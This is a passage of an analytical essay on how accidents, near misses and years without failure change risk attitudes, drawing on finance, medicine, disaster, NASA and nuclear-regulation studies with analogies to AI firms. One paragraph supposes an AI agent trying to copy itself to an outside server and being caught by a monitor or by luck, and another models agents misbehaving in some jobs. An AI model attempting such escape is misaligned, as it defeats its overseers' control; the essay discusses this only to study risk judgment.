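Experienced managers' greater caution is hard to explain only by cautious people lasting longer in the business, because inexperienced managers bought more of the securities if local house prices had risen quickly, and experienced managers who had avoided bad years behaved more like beginners. Incentives don't convincingly explain the difference either, because investors rewarded and punished both groups similarly for their performance. Chernenko and colleagues concede, however, that they cannot tell from records of holdings whether managers' beliefs changed or their willingness to take risk did.

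The inexperienced managers were complacent during the boom and then cut their holdings faster in the crisis. Their holdings fell from 8.5% to 3.5%, while those of experienced managers fell from 4.5% to 3.5%. Some of that drop came from losses on the underlying loans, but the inexperienced managers also sold more, even after accounting for investor withdrawals. It is harder to judge whether they overreacted, because the securities they held later suffered larger losses.

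Only 31% of the managers working in 2007 had managed money in 1998, so an industry can lose most of its first-hand memory of a crisis within nine years as new managers arrive. Firms may preserve some of that memory. Managers held less of the risky debt if their firm's bond funds had done badly in 1998, even after accounting for each manager's own results that year, and the link was stronger for managers who had been relatively new at the time. Managers with the Chartered Financial Analyst charter, a demanding professional qualification, also held less. The evidence that training helped beginners most is only suggestive.

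### Amsterdam lenders who lost nothing

A manager who lost money in 1998 may have become more cautious because he had less money, or perhaps because his reputation was damaged. *Leverage and Beliefs* (Koudijs and Voth, 2016) mostly avoids this problem by studying a near miss in Amsterdam. It uses notaries' records of 424 loans, secured by shares, that wealthy citizens made to investors between 1770 and 1775.

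Lenders lent less than the full value of the shares pledged as collateral. The difference, known as the haircut, protected them if the price fell. With a 20% haircut, shares worth 1,000 guilders supported a loan of 800. A group of speculators led by the Van Seppenwolde brothers had borrowed heavily to buy shares in the British East India Company, and when the price kept falling, the group went bankrupt just after Christmas 1772. Its lenders had to sell the shares when there was almost no trading. All of them recovered their loans in full, though many had only 2% or 3% to spare.

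The lenders who had dealt with the group then raised their average haircut on East India shares from 20.7% to 26.1%, while other lenders lowered theirs slightly, from 21.1% to 19.3%. Newspapers had covered the bankruptcy, and the affected lenders were no poorer. Borrowers and lenders found each other largely by chance, so borrowers did not all go to the more generous lenders.

Koudijs and Voth also checked whether the affected lenders had specialised in riskier business. A gap of more than five points remained when they compared these lenders with others who had held similar security and charged similar interest, and when they looked only at the three people who borrowed from both kinds of lender after the crisis. The second check is strict, but it covers only 16 pairs of borrowers and lenders. The whole study has only 56 loans from after the bankruptcy, 15 of them from lenders who had avoided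 the group.

Anyone following the share price had some reason to ask for more protection. Before mid-1772 it had fallen by 20% or more in only 1.1% of six-month periods, but between January 1770 and January 1773 it did so in over 7%. The frightened lenders may therefore have learned roughly the right lesson, while the others were complacent about a danger they had only read about. If AI companies behave like these lenders, a company that has a near miss will tighten its own precautions, but its competitors will change theirs little, even if it publishes a full account.

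### Political leaders and first-hand lessons

Much of the evidence on political leaders is historical argument, because they make fewer comparable decisions than lenders. In *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that leaders learn most from events that they experienced first-hand, that happened early in their adult lives, and that had large consequences for themselves or their country. He argued that any single event influences leaders less if they know about a wide range of others. He also thought that people pay more attention to what happened than to why, and so apply the lesson to cases that resemble the original only superficially.

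Harry Truman's account of the Korean War suggests that earlier events influenced his decision. He recalled thinking, on the way back to Washington in June 1950, of Manchuria, Ethiopia and Austria, where democracies had failed to stop aggressors in the 1930s. But he wrote this after the decision, and the comparison was also a good way to justify it. Historical cases can show how an experience might influence a leader, but not how often it does, because nobody counts the leaders who lived through the same events and drew a different lesson, or none.

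*How Prior Military Experience Influences the Future Militarized Behavior of Leaders* (Horowitz and Stam, 2014) compares how often leaders with different backgrounds started military disputes and wars, using data on more than 2,500 heads of state who held office between 1875 and 2004. Leaders who had served in the armed forces without seeing combat were among the most likely to start them, as were former rebels.

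Training may make force seem familiar and manageable, while combat adds direct knowledge of the harm it does. If so, partial experience of a danger would be worse than either full experience or none. The same may be true of chief executives who lived through disasters in childhood. But selection is a serious rival explanation. Many people choose whether to enlist, some soldiers seek out combat, and countries that expect a war may prefer a certain kind of leader. Comparing veterans with and without combat experience removes only some of the differences between those who enlist and those who don't.

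The closest AI equivalent of someone who served in the military without seeing combat might be an official who has taken part in many incident exercises but never handled a real incident. Exercises could make the official better prepared or merely more confident, and it is not possible to tell which from the military records.

### Doctors after a bad outcome

Doctors make the same kind of decision repeatedly, so researchers can compare a doctor's choices just before and after a single event. Hospital records are also more reliable than doctors' own accounts of what they do. In the Canadian survey *Impact of stated barriers on proposed warfarin prescription for atrial fibrillation*, doctors reported prescribing the blood thinner warfarin to 70–75% of their patients with atrial fibrillation, more than most estimates of its actual use.

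Atrial fibrillation is an irregular heartbeat that can send clots to the brain and cause strokes. Warfarin prevents many of those strokes but can cause serious bleeding. *Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry et al., 2006) used Ontario records to find 530 doctors who had a patient bleed severely on warfarin and who treated other patients with atrial fibrillation in the 90 days before and after. Their odds of prescribing warfarin to those other patients were 21% lower after the bleed. A doctor who had prescribed it to half of such patients would then prescribe it to about 44%. The estimate is uncertain, and the true drop could plausibly be much larger or zero.

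The researchers also checked whether doctors prescribed warfarin more often after a patient who was not taking it had a stroke, and found no significant change. Neither the bleeds nor the strokes changed how often doctors prescribed a different type of heart drug, so the drop in warfarin prescribing after a bleed was not part of a wider drop in prescribing.

*Heuristics in the delivery room* (Singh, 2021) analysed more than 86,000 deliveries. After a complication in one type of delivery, vaginal or caesarean, the doctor was more likely to use the other type for the next patient. One patient's complication is almost no guide to what the next patient needs, so this switching is clearer evidence of a mistake than the caution of the Amsterdam lenders.

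An event can also change a doctor's choices when the doctor has done nothing wrong. *The Influence of the Availability Heuristic on Physicians in the Emergency Department* (Ly, 2021) examined how often doctors tested breathless patients for a blood clot in the lung after finding one in an earlier patient. HealthDay (2021) reports a sample of 7,370 doctors and 416,720 visits to 104 hospitals for American veterans, with an average testing rate of 9%. In the ten days after doctors found a clot, their testing rate rose by about 1.4 percentage points, a relative increase of around 15%.

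Doctors at these hospitals are not personally liable for malpractice, so they are unlikely to be acting out of fear of a lawsuit. Missing a clot might affect them differently from finding one. First10EM's *Empirical evidence of the availability bias in emergency medicine* accepts that legal worries could change a doctor's practice after a missed diagnosis, but doubts that they cause most unnecessary testing. It suggests that doctors just hate being wrong.

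### Harm from acting and harm from not acting

The warfarin study suggests that doctors learn more from harm they caused than from harm they failed to prevent. It found no change after strokes, but this does not prove that there was none, and only a direct comparison of the two reactions could show that they differ. The reasons doctors give for withholding the drug also fit this interpretation, because the most common ones concern harm the drug might do. The review *Warfarin and atrial fibrillation* lists the top two as the risk of falls, which can lead to bleeding, and a previous haemorrhage.

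This is partly because harm from acting is easier to trace. When a patient on warfarin bleeds, the doctor knows that the prescription probably contributed, but when an untreated patient has a stroke, it looks like the natural course of the disease, and nobody can be sure that warfarin would have prevented it. People also tend to feel more responsible for harm they cause than for equal harm they allow, which psychologists call omission bias.

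The delivery-room results suggest that whether doctors can see a link between a complication and their own decision matters at least as much as whether they acted. An obstetrician attends the birth whichever method they choose, so a complication with either method follows from a choice they remember making. If doctors cared only about avoiding intervention, a complication in a vaginal delivery would not push them towards surgery.

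Clinical trials have already measured the risks of bleeding and stroke in thousands of patients, so under Bayes' rule one more case of either should not change a doctor's estimate much. Doctors who ignore a stroke are therefore responding almost correctly, but they are wrong to react to a bleed. If every bleed makes a doctor a little more reluctant to treat and no stroke offsets it, the small reactions will add up over a career and the doctor will end up treating too few patients.

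What counts as acting depends on the person's job. For the head of an AI company, releasing a model is an act and delaying it is an omission. After a harmful release, the company may become too cautious, and it will never meet the people a delayed product would have helped. For a legislator, passing a law is the act, so harm from an unregulated system comes from not acting, while a law that drives away useful products is a mistake that can be traced to the legislator. The same incident could therefore make an executive overreact and leave a legislator complacent, although public anger may change that by making inaction look like a choice.

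### Why some effects last decades and others days

The professional records differ enormously in how long an experience continued to matter:

| Experience | Record | How long the change lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a clot in a patient's lung | Ly | About ten days, with no detectable change in the next fifty |
| Nearly losing money on a loan | Koudijs and Voth | Mostly gone within two years, though the estimate is imprecise |
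| Poor results in the 1998 market turmoil | Chernenko and colleagues | Still visible in 2007 |
| Living through German hyperinflation as a child | Malmendier and colleagues | Still visible more than fifty years later |

The last row describes Henry Wallich, who was born in Germany in 1914 and lived through the hyperinflation of 1921 to 1924, when prices at one point rose by tens of thousands of per cent a month. As a Federal Reserve governor from 1974 to 1986, he dissented more often than any other member in its history, and 24 of his 26 dissents in the study were hawkish. Wallich also came from a family of bankers and served during the worst American inflation in decades, so the hyperinflation is not the only possible cause. He was at most ten when it ended, well before the impressionable years.

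The size of the event clearly explains part of the difference. Hyperinflation destroyed savings across a whole country for years, whereas finding a clot is routine good medicine and does the doctor no harm. A personal stake may matter for the same reason. After a bleed, the drop in warfarin prescribing was larger among patients the doctors treated later, whereas the effect of finding a clot was smaller among later patients.

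The clot effect vanished too quickly for new evidence to explain it. The average doctor in that study saw only about 57 breathless patients over up to eight years, so few could have seen many patients without clots in ten days. More likely, the clot stopped coming to mind, which can happen even if the doctor never changed their estimate of the risk.

Central bankers, at the other extreme, receive new inflation figures all the time, yet their views still differ because each member adds those figures to a different personal history of inflation. The study measures the effect of this accumulated experience rather than that of a single event. One surprising quarter changes a member's estimates very little, and the large differences around 1980 came from a decade of high inflation. A run of AI incidents over several years could therefore have a lasting effect on the risk attitudes of people who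 would have forgotten any one of them within weeks.

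## Field studies and experiments on disasters, near misses and years without failure

Most of the lenders, fund managers and doctors who had a bad experience at work became more cautious. Survivors of natural disasters respond less predictably. Baumann (2016) collected 58 studies of how various shocks change people's willingness to take risks. About half found a decrease, a quarter found an increase, and the rest found no effect or a mixed one. If AI incidents have similarly varied effects, some people who live through one will become more willing to take risks.

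Disasters are useful to researchers because they don't depend on the victims' own behaviour. A fund manager's bad year may reflect recklessness, but an earthquake affects cautious and reckless people alike. The main weakness of studying disasters is that people partly choose where they live, so their exposure may still reflect their attitude to risk.

### Bolder men in Japan, more cautious villagers in Indonesia

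Hanaoka, Shigeoka and Watanabe (2015), in *Do Risk Preferences Change?*, compared the answers that 3,221 people in 226 Japanese municipalities gave to the same survey question before and after the earthquake of 11 March 2011, the strongest in the country's modern records. The national survey asked them in January and February 2011, and again the following winter, whether they would buy an imaginary lottery ticket at each of eight prices. The ticket gave a 50% chance of winning ¥100,000, then about $1,000. Because the question stated the same odds both times, a different answer suggests a change in risk preference rather than in belief about risk.

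Men in badly shaken places became more willing to gamble. Above an intensity of 4 on the Japanese scale, a two-point increase, which means about ten times the ground acceleration, was associated with a rise of roughly ¥3,000 in the price men would pay for a gamble. The average price before the earthquake was ¥13,100, and the rise is almost half the original gap between men and women. Men ended up more willing to gamble than before only where the intensity exceeded about 5.3, strong enough to make walking difficult. Women in the worst-shaken places may have become slightly more cautious, but that result was not robust.

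The men's behaviour changed too. Men in badly shaken places were more likely to gamble at least once a week, and there was weaker evidence that they were more likely to drink heavily. A 2016 follow-up with 2,076 people found the same pattern, according to the American Economic Association's *Re-evaluating risk* (2018). The men's change was almost as large after five years as after one, whereas under the declining weights in *Depression Babies* it should have faded somewhat.

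Hardly any of these people had been through the worst of the disaster. Most of the deaths came from the tsunami, and only six of the 226 municipalities in the survey had residents in flooded areas. The survey included none of the 11 municipalities directly affected by the Fukushima nuclear accident. Most of the men had therefore felt violent shaking but had not seen mass death.

Cameron and Shah (2013), in *Risk-Taking Behavior in the Wake of Natural Disasters*, found the opposite reaction in rural Indonesia. In October 2008 they offered about 1,550 people in 120 villages of East Java a choice of six gambles for real money. The safest paid a day's wage for certain, while the two riskiest paid twice as much on average. Overall, 17% of players chose one of the two riskiest. Players in villages that had suffered a flood or an earthquake in the previous three years were 7 percentage points less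 likely to do so.

About a year later, the researchers asked the same households how likely a flood was in the next twelve months. Those who had experienced a flood put the probability at 42.6% on average, and the others at 12%. The historical rate was about 3%. Under the Bayesian formula used for flood insurance, a single flood should raise an estimate from 3% to 42.6% only if the earlier belief rested on about a year and a half of evidence. Most villagers had far more evidence than that. Some villages had flooded several times, which would justify a larger increase, but the answers still look like a clear overreaction.

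The players could see that each gamble was a choice between two marbles, so their fear of floods can't have changed the odds they faced. Cameron and Shah suggest that people who expect another disaster feel they already carry enough risk and avoid taking on more. Cameron and Shah also accept that underlying preferences may have changed. An AI executive who expects another incident might similarly turn down a gamble that has nothing to do with AI safety, such as an expensive acquisition.

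The caution eventually wore off. Disasters in 2005, which had done the most damage, still had a large effect in 2008, but those between 2000 and 2004 had no detectable effect. The exaggerated fear of floods also faded after about five years.

### Why the disaster studies disagree

Timing explains some of the disagreement. Eckel, El-Gamal and Wilson (2009), in *Risk loving after the storm*, offered gambles to people evacuated to Houston after Hurricane Katrina, to another sample of evacuees a year later, and to similar Houston residents. The first group, especially the women, had a strong taste for risk, which Eckel and colleagues attribute to trauma and stress. Ingwersen, Frankenberg and Thomas (2023), in *Evolution of Risk Aversion over Five Years after a Major Natural Disaster*, also found that survivors directly exposed to the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami were more willing to take risks than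 other people, but the difference had disappeared a year later. Decisions made in the first weeks after an AI incident may likewise be a poor guide to how the same people will behave once the stress has passed.

Several studies found differences between men and women, but the pattern is not consistent. Men became more willing to take risks in Japan, while women's results stood out after Katrina. Rockmore (2021), in *The Stability and Evolution of Risk Attitudes and Time Preferences*, found that the effects of the 2006 earthquake near Yogyakarta in Indonesia differed strongly between men and women after one year and had disappeared within eight.

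| Disaster | Study | Comparison | Change | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquake in Japan, 2011 | Hanaoka and colleagues | Same people before and after | Men bolder, women unclear | At least five years |
| Floods and earthquakes in East Java | Cameron and Shah | Villages with and without a recent disaster | More cautious | Up to about five years |
| Hurricane Katrina, 2005 | Eckel and colleagues | Evacuees soon after, other evacuees a year later, Houston residents | Bolder at first | Apparently less than a year |
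| Indian Ocean tsunami, 2004 | Ingwersen and colleagues | Exposed and unexposed people over five years | Bolder at first | Less than a year |
| Yogyakarta earthquake, 2006 | Rockmore | Affected and neighbouring communities | Different for men and women | Gone within eight years |

Results can also depend on whether risk taking was measured before the disaster. When Hanaoka and colleagues reran their analysis with only the survey from after the earthquake, they no longer found greater boldness among the men. Before the disaster, risk-averse people had tended to live in places with a lower forecast risk of major earthquakes, so comparing places only afterwards mixed old differences with new ones. The East Java study is open to the same objection because it had no earlier measure of risk taking. However, it found that affected and unaffected villages had similar levels of poverty and education,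 and that disasters did not lead more people to move away.

However, some studies that followed the same people over time found that they became more cautious. *Extreme Weather Events Impact Risk Tolerance and Time Preferences* (Jaramillo, LaFave and Novak, 2025) used repeated surveys of Indonesians and found that each extra year of low rainfall made people more likely to be risk averse. *The Heterogeneous Impacts of Natural Disasters on Risk Preferences in Indonesia* (2021) also used longitudinal data, and found that disasters increased risk aversion for a decade. *Global Evidence of the Impacts of Natural Disasters on Economic Preferences* (Constantino, d'Adda and colleagues, 2024) covered 64 countries and found that recent exposure to disasters made people more risk averse on average. Caution is therefore the more common reaction, but any particular group may react differently.

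Some experiences change people's attitudes to only one kind of risk. *Experience of the COVID-19 pandemic in Wuhan leads to a lasting increase* compared people from Hubei, the province where the pandemic began, with people from elsewhere in China. Participants could open up to 100 boxes for money, knowing that one contained a bomb that would destroy their winnings. The two groups took similar risks in this game, but those from Hubei kept more distance from other people. This resembles the finding that poor returns on shares put investors off shares but not bonds.

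### Chief executives who grew up near disasters

Whether a bad experience leads people to take more or less risk may also depend on how bad it was. Bernile, Bhagwat and Rau (2017), in *What Doesn't Kill You Will Only Make You More Risk-Loving*, compared the heads of listed American companies by how many people natural disasters killed in their birthplaces when they were between 5 and 15. Executives with moderate exposure to deadly disasters ran more aggressive companies, with more debt, less cash in reserve and more acquisitions, while those with extreme exposure ran more conservative ones.

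A child who lives through a flood that kills a few strangers may learn that disasters are survivable, while one who sees a town destroyed may learn how bad they can be. This explanation is a guess, because the company records contain decisions rather than thoughts. The measure of exposure is also rough, since two children from the same county may have had very different experiences of the same flood, or one may have moved away before it happened. Selection is another problem, because a frightened child may be less likely to become a chief executive.

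The result fits Japan, where the men who became bolder had mostly escaped the worst, but it fits the other disasters less well. The East Java villagers became more cautious after the floods and earthquakes of 2005 to 2008, even though nobody in their villages was killed. Survivors of the tsunami were at first bolder, even though it killed enormous numbers of people. Severity therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may matter more for childhood experiences that people have had decades to absorb.

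The severity of an incident matters in studies of AI executives. If a contained incident makes executives bolder and a deadly one makes them more cautious, the two effects could cancel out when a researcher asks only whether their company has ever had a serious incident. The researcher would then wrongly conclude that incidents have no effect.

The executives' ages also fit poorly with the impressionable-years hypothesis, because the disasters happened well before they were 18. *Scarred by Nature* (Gavresi and Sintos, 2025) supports the hypothesis, using about 257,000 answers from the European Social Survey matched with national disaster records. People whose countries had more disasters when they were 18 to 25 described themselves as more averse to risk later in life, while disasters at later ages had no clear effect. But an increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with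 an increase of only 0.013 standard deviations in risk aversion, far too little to notice in any one person.

### Two ways to read a near miss

Near misses, like disasters, can make people either more cautious or bolder, and experiments show more clearly what determines which. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked people, including NASA staff and contractors, to judge the manager of an imaginary uncrewed space mission. Because time was short, the manager had not investigated a possible design flaw or obtained an outside review. Some participants read that the mission succeeded, others that the flaw destroyed it, and others that there was a near miss, in which the flaw caused trouble after launch and the mission survived only by luck.

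The manager made the same decisions in every version, so ratings of those decisions should have been the same. But participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and the manager whose mission failed much lower. Even people who worked in the space industry judged the decisions by their outcome. A company that promotes managers on results would reward the lucky one and might never investigate the flaw.

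In another of their experiments, participants controlled a Mars rover and had to decide whether to drive on when the forecast warned of a severe dust storm. All of them knew the probability that a storm would wreck the rover. Those who had learned that the rover had come through earlier storms unharmed were more likely to drive. They accepted the same probability but felt that driving was less dangerous. This is a mistake if the stated odds are right, because earlier luck doesn't protect the rover from the next storm. Anyone who doubted the odds could reasonably have treated its survival as some evidence that the risk was lower.

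A near miss can also make people more careful. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (2012), Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin gave people different accounts of past escapes from hazards such as hurricanes. People told only that a disaster had not happened underestimated the next danger and took fewer precautions, while those given signs of how close it had come took more precautions.

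The effect of a near miss depends on how people count it. People who think "we escaped" count it as a success, which lowers their estimate of the risk and makes the hazard feel familiar, while people who think "we almost failed" count it as close to a failure and can easily picture the worse outcome. Under Bayes' rule, too, a near miss lowers the estimate if it counts as a quiet year and raises it if it counts as an accident. The Amsterdam lenders evidently counted their narrow escape as closer to a loss.

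Airlines seem to follow the same pattern outside the laboratory. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) studied American carriers from 1990 to 2007. The carriers became safer after accidents, including those at other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious, but not after near misses that gave no clear sign of serious danger.

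Which reading is right depends on how likely the same events were to end badly. An AI agent might, for example, try to copy itself to an outside server and be stopped. If the company's monitor would have caught nearly every such attempt, the company has good evidence that its defences work, and the event wasn't really a near miss. If the attempt was stopped only because an engineer happened to be looking at the right screen, the company was lucky and should be worried. Staff who haven't estimated how often such events would end badly have little but their mood to guide them in choosing between the two readings.

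### What ten quiet years can teach

Most people who work on a rare danger will go for years without even a near miss. Their knowledge of it then comes from descriptions, such as a report that gives the probability of an accident, and from their own experience of nothing going wrong.

Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev (2004), in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, showed that people treat the same gamble differently depending on how they learn about it. In one problem, participants could accept a certain loss of 3 points or take a 10% chance of losing 32. Some read the odds, while others learned about them by clicking two buttons that each produced a sample outcome, as many times as they liked, before making one choice that counted. Of those who read the odds, 64% accepted the certain loss, compared with 28% of those who sampled.

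The samplers typically stopped after about 15 clicks, or seven or eight on each button. In seven draws, a loss with a 10% probability has a 48% chance of never appearing. Many participants therefore gambled on an option that they had never seen produce a loss. The groups were small, but Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) confirmed the gap in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, which covered more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. Small samples were the largest cause. A gap remained even when people had seen outcomes in nearly the right proportions, so how people use what they have seen also contributes. The size of the gap also varied with the kind of choice.

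Nobody can click a button to sample another decade of AI development. If the yearly risk of a serious accident is p and the years are independent, the probability of seeing none in n years is:

(1 − p)^n

Among people with ten years' experience, 90% will have seen no accident if the yearly risk is 1%, and 60% will have seen none if it is 5%. Most people would be equally reassured in either case, although the second risk is five times the first. Ten years without an accident favour the 1% figure over the 5% figure by only about 1.5 to 1, so someone who began by thinking them equally likely should end up giving the lower figure a probability of 60%. Even with a yearly risk of 26%, one decade in twenty would pass without an accident.

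These percentages apply to people whose experiences are separate, such as the managers of a hundred different chemical plants. If the yearly risk at each plant is 1%, about ten of the hundred will have had an accident within ten years and can warn the others. AI researchers, however, mostly watch the same few companies. For an accident large enough to affect the whole industry, the 90% is instead the probability that nobody in the field has seen one, so even if many experienced people agree that nothing terrible has happened, their agreement may amount to a single observation.

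People who judge a rare danger from experience underestimate it when they haven't encountered it. The East Java villagers, by contrast, had experienced recent floods and vastly overestimated the risk. Relying on a short personal record can therefore make most of a profession complacent and cause the few members who were present when something went wrong to overreact.

### Warnings that don't come true

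Most people who hear a public warning have never experienced the harm it describes. When nothing happens, their experience seems to contradict the warning, and they might ignore the next one. In *Cry Wolf* (1984), the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz reported laboratory experiments in which people expected an electric shock, the experimenter cancelled it, and the next threat frightened them less.

The cry-wolf effect is weaker outside the laboratory. *Crying Wolf* (Dow and Cutter, 1998) surveyed people on the Carolina coast after two hurricanes threatened it in the summer of 1996. The earlier false alarm had little influence on whether residents left when the second storm approached. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are also false alarms. *Cry Wolf Effect?* (Lim, Liu and Egnoto, 2019) used surveys of 4,162 people in the south-eastern United States and found no sign that people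 in counties with more false alarms were less likely to take shelter. Respondents did not know how often their local warnings were wrong, and generally overestimated their accuracy.

The best evidence on the other side comes from deaths and injuries. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 hurt more people in areas where a higher proportion of warnings were false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in that proportion was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths. Areas with many false alarms may differ in other ways that the study couldn't control for, but casualties are more reliable evidence than people's accounts of what they would do. In a laboratory test by LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, participants decided whether to salt roads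 on cold nights. Very frequent false alarms led to worse decisions, but slightly reducing their number made no significant difference. Giving participants the probability of frost helped more.

These studies suggest that false alarms reduce trust somewhat, without making most people ignore warnings. It is less clear that this result carries over to AI, where some alarming predictions have already failed to come true. Tornadoes strike regularly, so people who live with false alarms also see correct warnings, whereas nobody has seen a correct warning of an AI catastrophe. Sheltering from a tornado also takes only a few minutes, while delaying an AI system may cost a company months of revenue. Executives who lost that revenue because of a false alarm may become more sceptical than homeowners who spent a quarter of an hour in the basement.

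### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

On 28 January 1986, hot gas burned through a joint in one of the space shuttle Challenger's booster rockets, and all seven people on board died. Rubber O-rings were supposed to seal the joint. Engineers had known for more than four years that the rings sometimes came back damaged.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan reconstructed those years in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The design did not allow for any erosion of the O-rings, but engineers found some after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They studied it, decided that the joint had enough margin to tolerate that much damage, and approved further flights. When later flights came back with more damage, they judged it against what they had already accepted. Vaughan called this the normalisation of deviance. Each safe return made the problem look better understood, though it could also have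 been seen as a near miss.

Vaughan argued that managers mostly followed the safety rules before the accident and recorded their reasons at each step. A popular explanation is that they knowingly broke the rules under pressure to launch. Vaughan's account is more worrying for AI companies, because a company could faithfully follow its own safety policy while the behaviour it regards as normal gets steadily worse.

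The forecast for the launch was far colder than for any previous one. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching because cold might stiffen the O-rings, but they could not prove it, and their managers overruled them. They had mainly discussed flights with damaged rings, which had taken place in both warm and cool weather. The presidential commission that investigated the accident pointed out that the undamaged flights mattered too. Some O-ring damage had occurred on every launch with the joint below about 18°C, but on only a few of the warmer ones.

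One accident can't show how often this kind of drift ends in disaster. Many organisations tolerate small deviations for decades without harm, and sociologists rarely write books about these cases. Still, for all its impact, the loss of Challenger did not make NASA suspicious of every kind of damage that its shuttles had so far survived. Foam regularly broke off the shuttle's fuel tank and hit the spacecraft, and officials came to treat it as a maintenance problem. In 2003 a foam strike led to the loss of Columbia and its crew of seven.

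### Safe records from weaker systems

The shuttle's safe flights in mild weather were poor evidence about a launch near freezing, because the cold changed how the joint worked. A new AI system can differ from its predecessors at least as much. The rate of serious accidents depends on two things:

serious accidents per job = misbehaviours per job × probability that a misbehaviour causes serious harm

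A weak system may have a clean record only because its misbehaviour very rarely does serious harm. Suppose an AI agent misbehaves in 5% of its jobs, but only one in a thousand of those misbehaviours does serious harm. That is one serious accident per 20,000 jobs on average, so there is a 61% chance that 10,000 jobs will pass without any. If a stronger agent misbehaves equally often, but has enough skill and access to do serious harm one time in ten, the same 10,000 jobs would produce about 50 serious accidents. The first agent's accident record contained no hint of this, but a count of its misbehaviours would have.

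The simple Bayesian formula can allow for the difference by giving old evidence less weight. Ten quiet years lower a weakly held estimate of 1% to 0.91% if every year counts fully. If each year with weaker systems counts for only a tenth as much, the ten years count as one year, and the estimate falls only to 0.99%. There is no agreed way to choose that fraction, but it should be close to one for a minor update and close to zero for a system that can do things no earlier one could.

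Old accidents, like old successes, should count for less in judging current risk. If a company has since fixed the fault behind an incident, or trained its newer systems to misbehave less often, the danger from that fault is now lower than the incident suggests, and someone who still reacts as if nothing had changed may be overreacting.

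## Historical cases: how accidents changed the regulation of nuclear power, drugs and gene therapy

Laws and agencies can keep an industry cautious after everyone who remembers an accident has retired, because a rule stays in force until someone repeals it. Histories of regulation cover long enough periods to show this. Their main weakness is that nobody can observe how the same country would have developed without the accident.

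### How one accident becomes a lasting rule

The political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals that harm is possible. The harm must fall, or be able to fall, on a particular place or group, and policymakers and the public must learn of the event at almost the same time. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues (2021) use this definition to argue that even Covid-19 was not a focusing event, because it spread over months and experts had expected something like it. An AI harm that built up gradually would not qualify either.

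Birkland calls such events "potential" focusing events because many attract attention and then change nothing. Whether they lead to change depends largely on what people had prepared beforehand. Birkland writes in *After Disaster* that Congress had been deadlocked over oil-spill legislation for fourteen years when the Exxon Valdez ran aground, and that public outrage at the visible damage ended the deadlock. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island, whose effects were intangible, had less concrete results.

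Public alarm can also grow after an accident without any new evidence. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) describes two ways this happens. People who know little about a danger treat other people's alarm as evidence, and their own alarm then helps to convince others. People with doubts keep quiet for fear of seeming callous, so agreement seems wider than it is. Campaigners, companies or officials who stand to gain can encourage this process. One of Kuran and Sunstein's examples is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in New York State beside a buried chemical dump. Alarm there in 1978 helped to produce a costly national programme for cleaning up toxic sites, although they think the evidence that the dump had made residents ill is weak.

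The same thing can happen with reassurance. If everyone at a company praises its safety record, an engineer who has doubts may say nothing.

Attention to an accident usually fades within months, so its effects last only if someone builds them into something that works without attention, such as a statute, a permanent agency or a system for promoting officials. If officials' careers suffer when they approve something harmful but not when they delay something useful, they will be cautious whatever their own attitude to risk. But a new law doesn't prove that anyone learned much. DeLeo and colleagues point out that many laws passed after disasters just give existing programmes more money.

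### Three Mile Island after years without harm

In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. The operators misread their instruments and reduced the emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at low power and someone noticed the valve in time. Eighteen months later the same type of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Nobody had warned the operators there about the near miss. They made a similar mistake, and part of the reactor core melted.

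The presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, partly blamed complacency. Nuclear plants had run for years without hurting any member of the public, and the commission concluded that the belief in their safety had grown into a conviction.

The Three Mile Island accident did too little harm to measure, according to AI Impacts. But about 140,000 people left the area, as The Option Space recounts in an essay on AI warning shots. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a cover-up at a nuclear plant, had opened twelve days earlier. Regulators and the industry then took measures that dealt directly with what had gone wrong. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its rules on operator training and emergency planning. The industry set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which compared plants with one another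 so that badly run ones faced pressure from their peers.

After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American regulators approved no new commercial reactors until 2012. The industry was already struggling with its costs before the accident, and Hultman and Koomey (2013) found that 40% of all American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before it. The accident probably made a decline worse and gave people a simple explanation for it. Koomey, in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, quotes newspaper articles that repeat or describe the view that the accident caused the whole gap.

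### Chernobyl, Fukushima and the politics of fear

The explosion at Chernobyl in Soviet Ukraine on 26 April 1986 was far worse. About 30 people died within three months, and the World Health Organization estimates about 9,000 later cancer deaths, a figure others dispute. The Soviet government admitted the accident only after Swedish monitors detected the radiation.

Within five months of the Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on two treaties, one on warning other countries about nuclear accidents and one on helping them to respond. The Option Space attributes this speed partly to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which already employed technical experts and lawyers and had the Soviet Union as a member. Nuclear operators also set up a world association modelled on the American inspection body. The Fukushima accident of 2011, which followed an earthquake and tsunami in Japan, received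 the same maximum severity rating as Chernobyl, but internationally it led only to a non-binding action plan.

National reactions were often stronger. Italy closed all its nuclear plants after a referendum in 1987. Japan shut down its whole fleet after Fukushima, and Germany decided to close its reactors for good. Germany had been moving toward a phase-out for decades, and a 2002 law had already required one. Angela Merkel's government extended the deadlines a few months before the accident, then reversed that decision afterwards.

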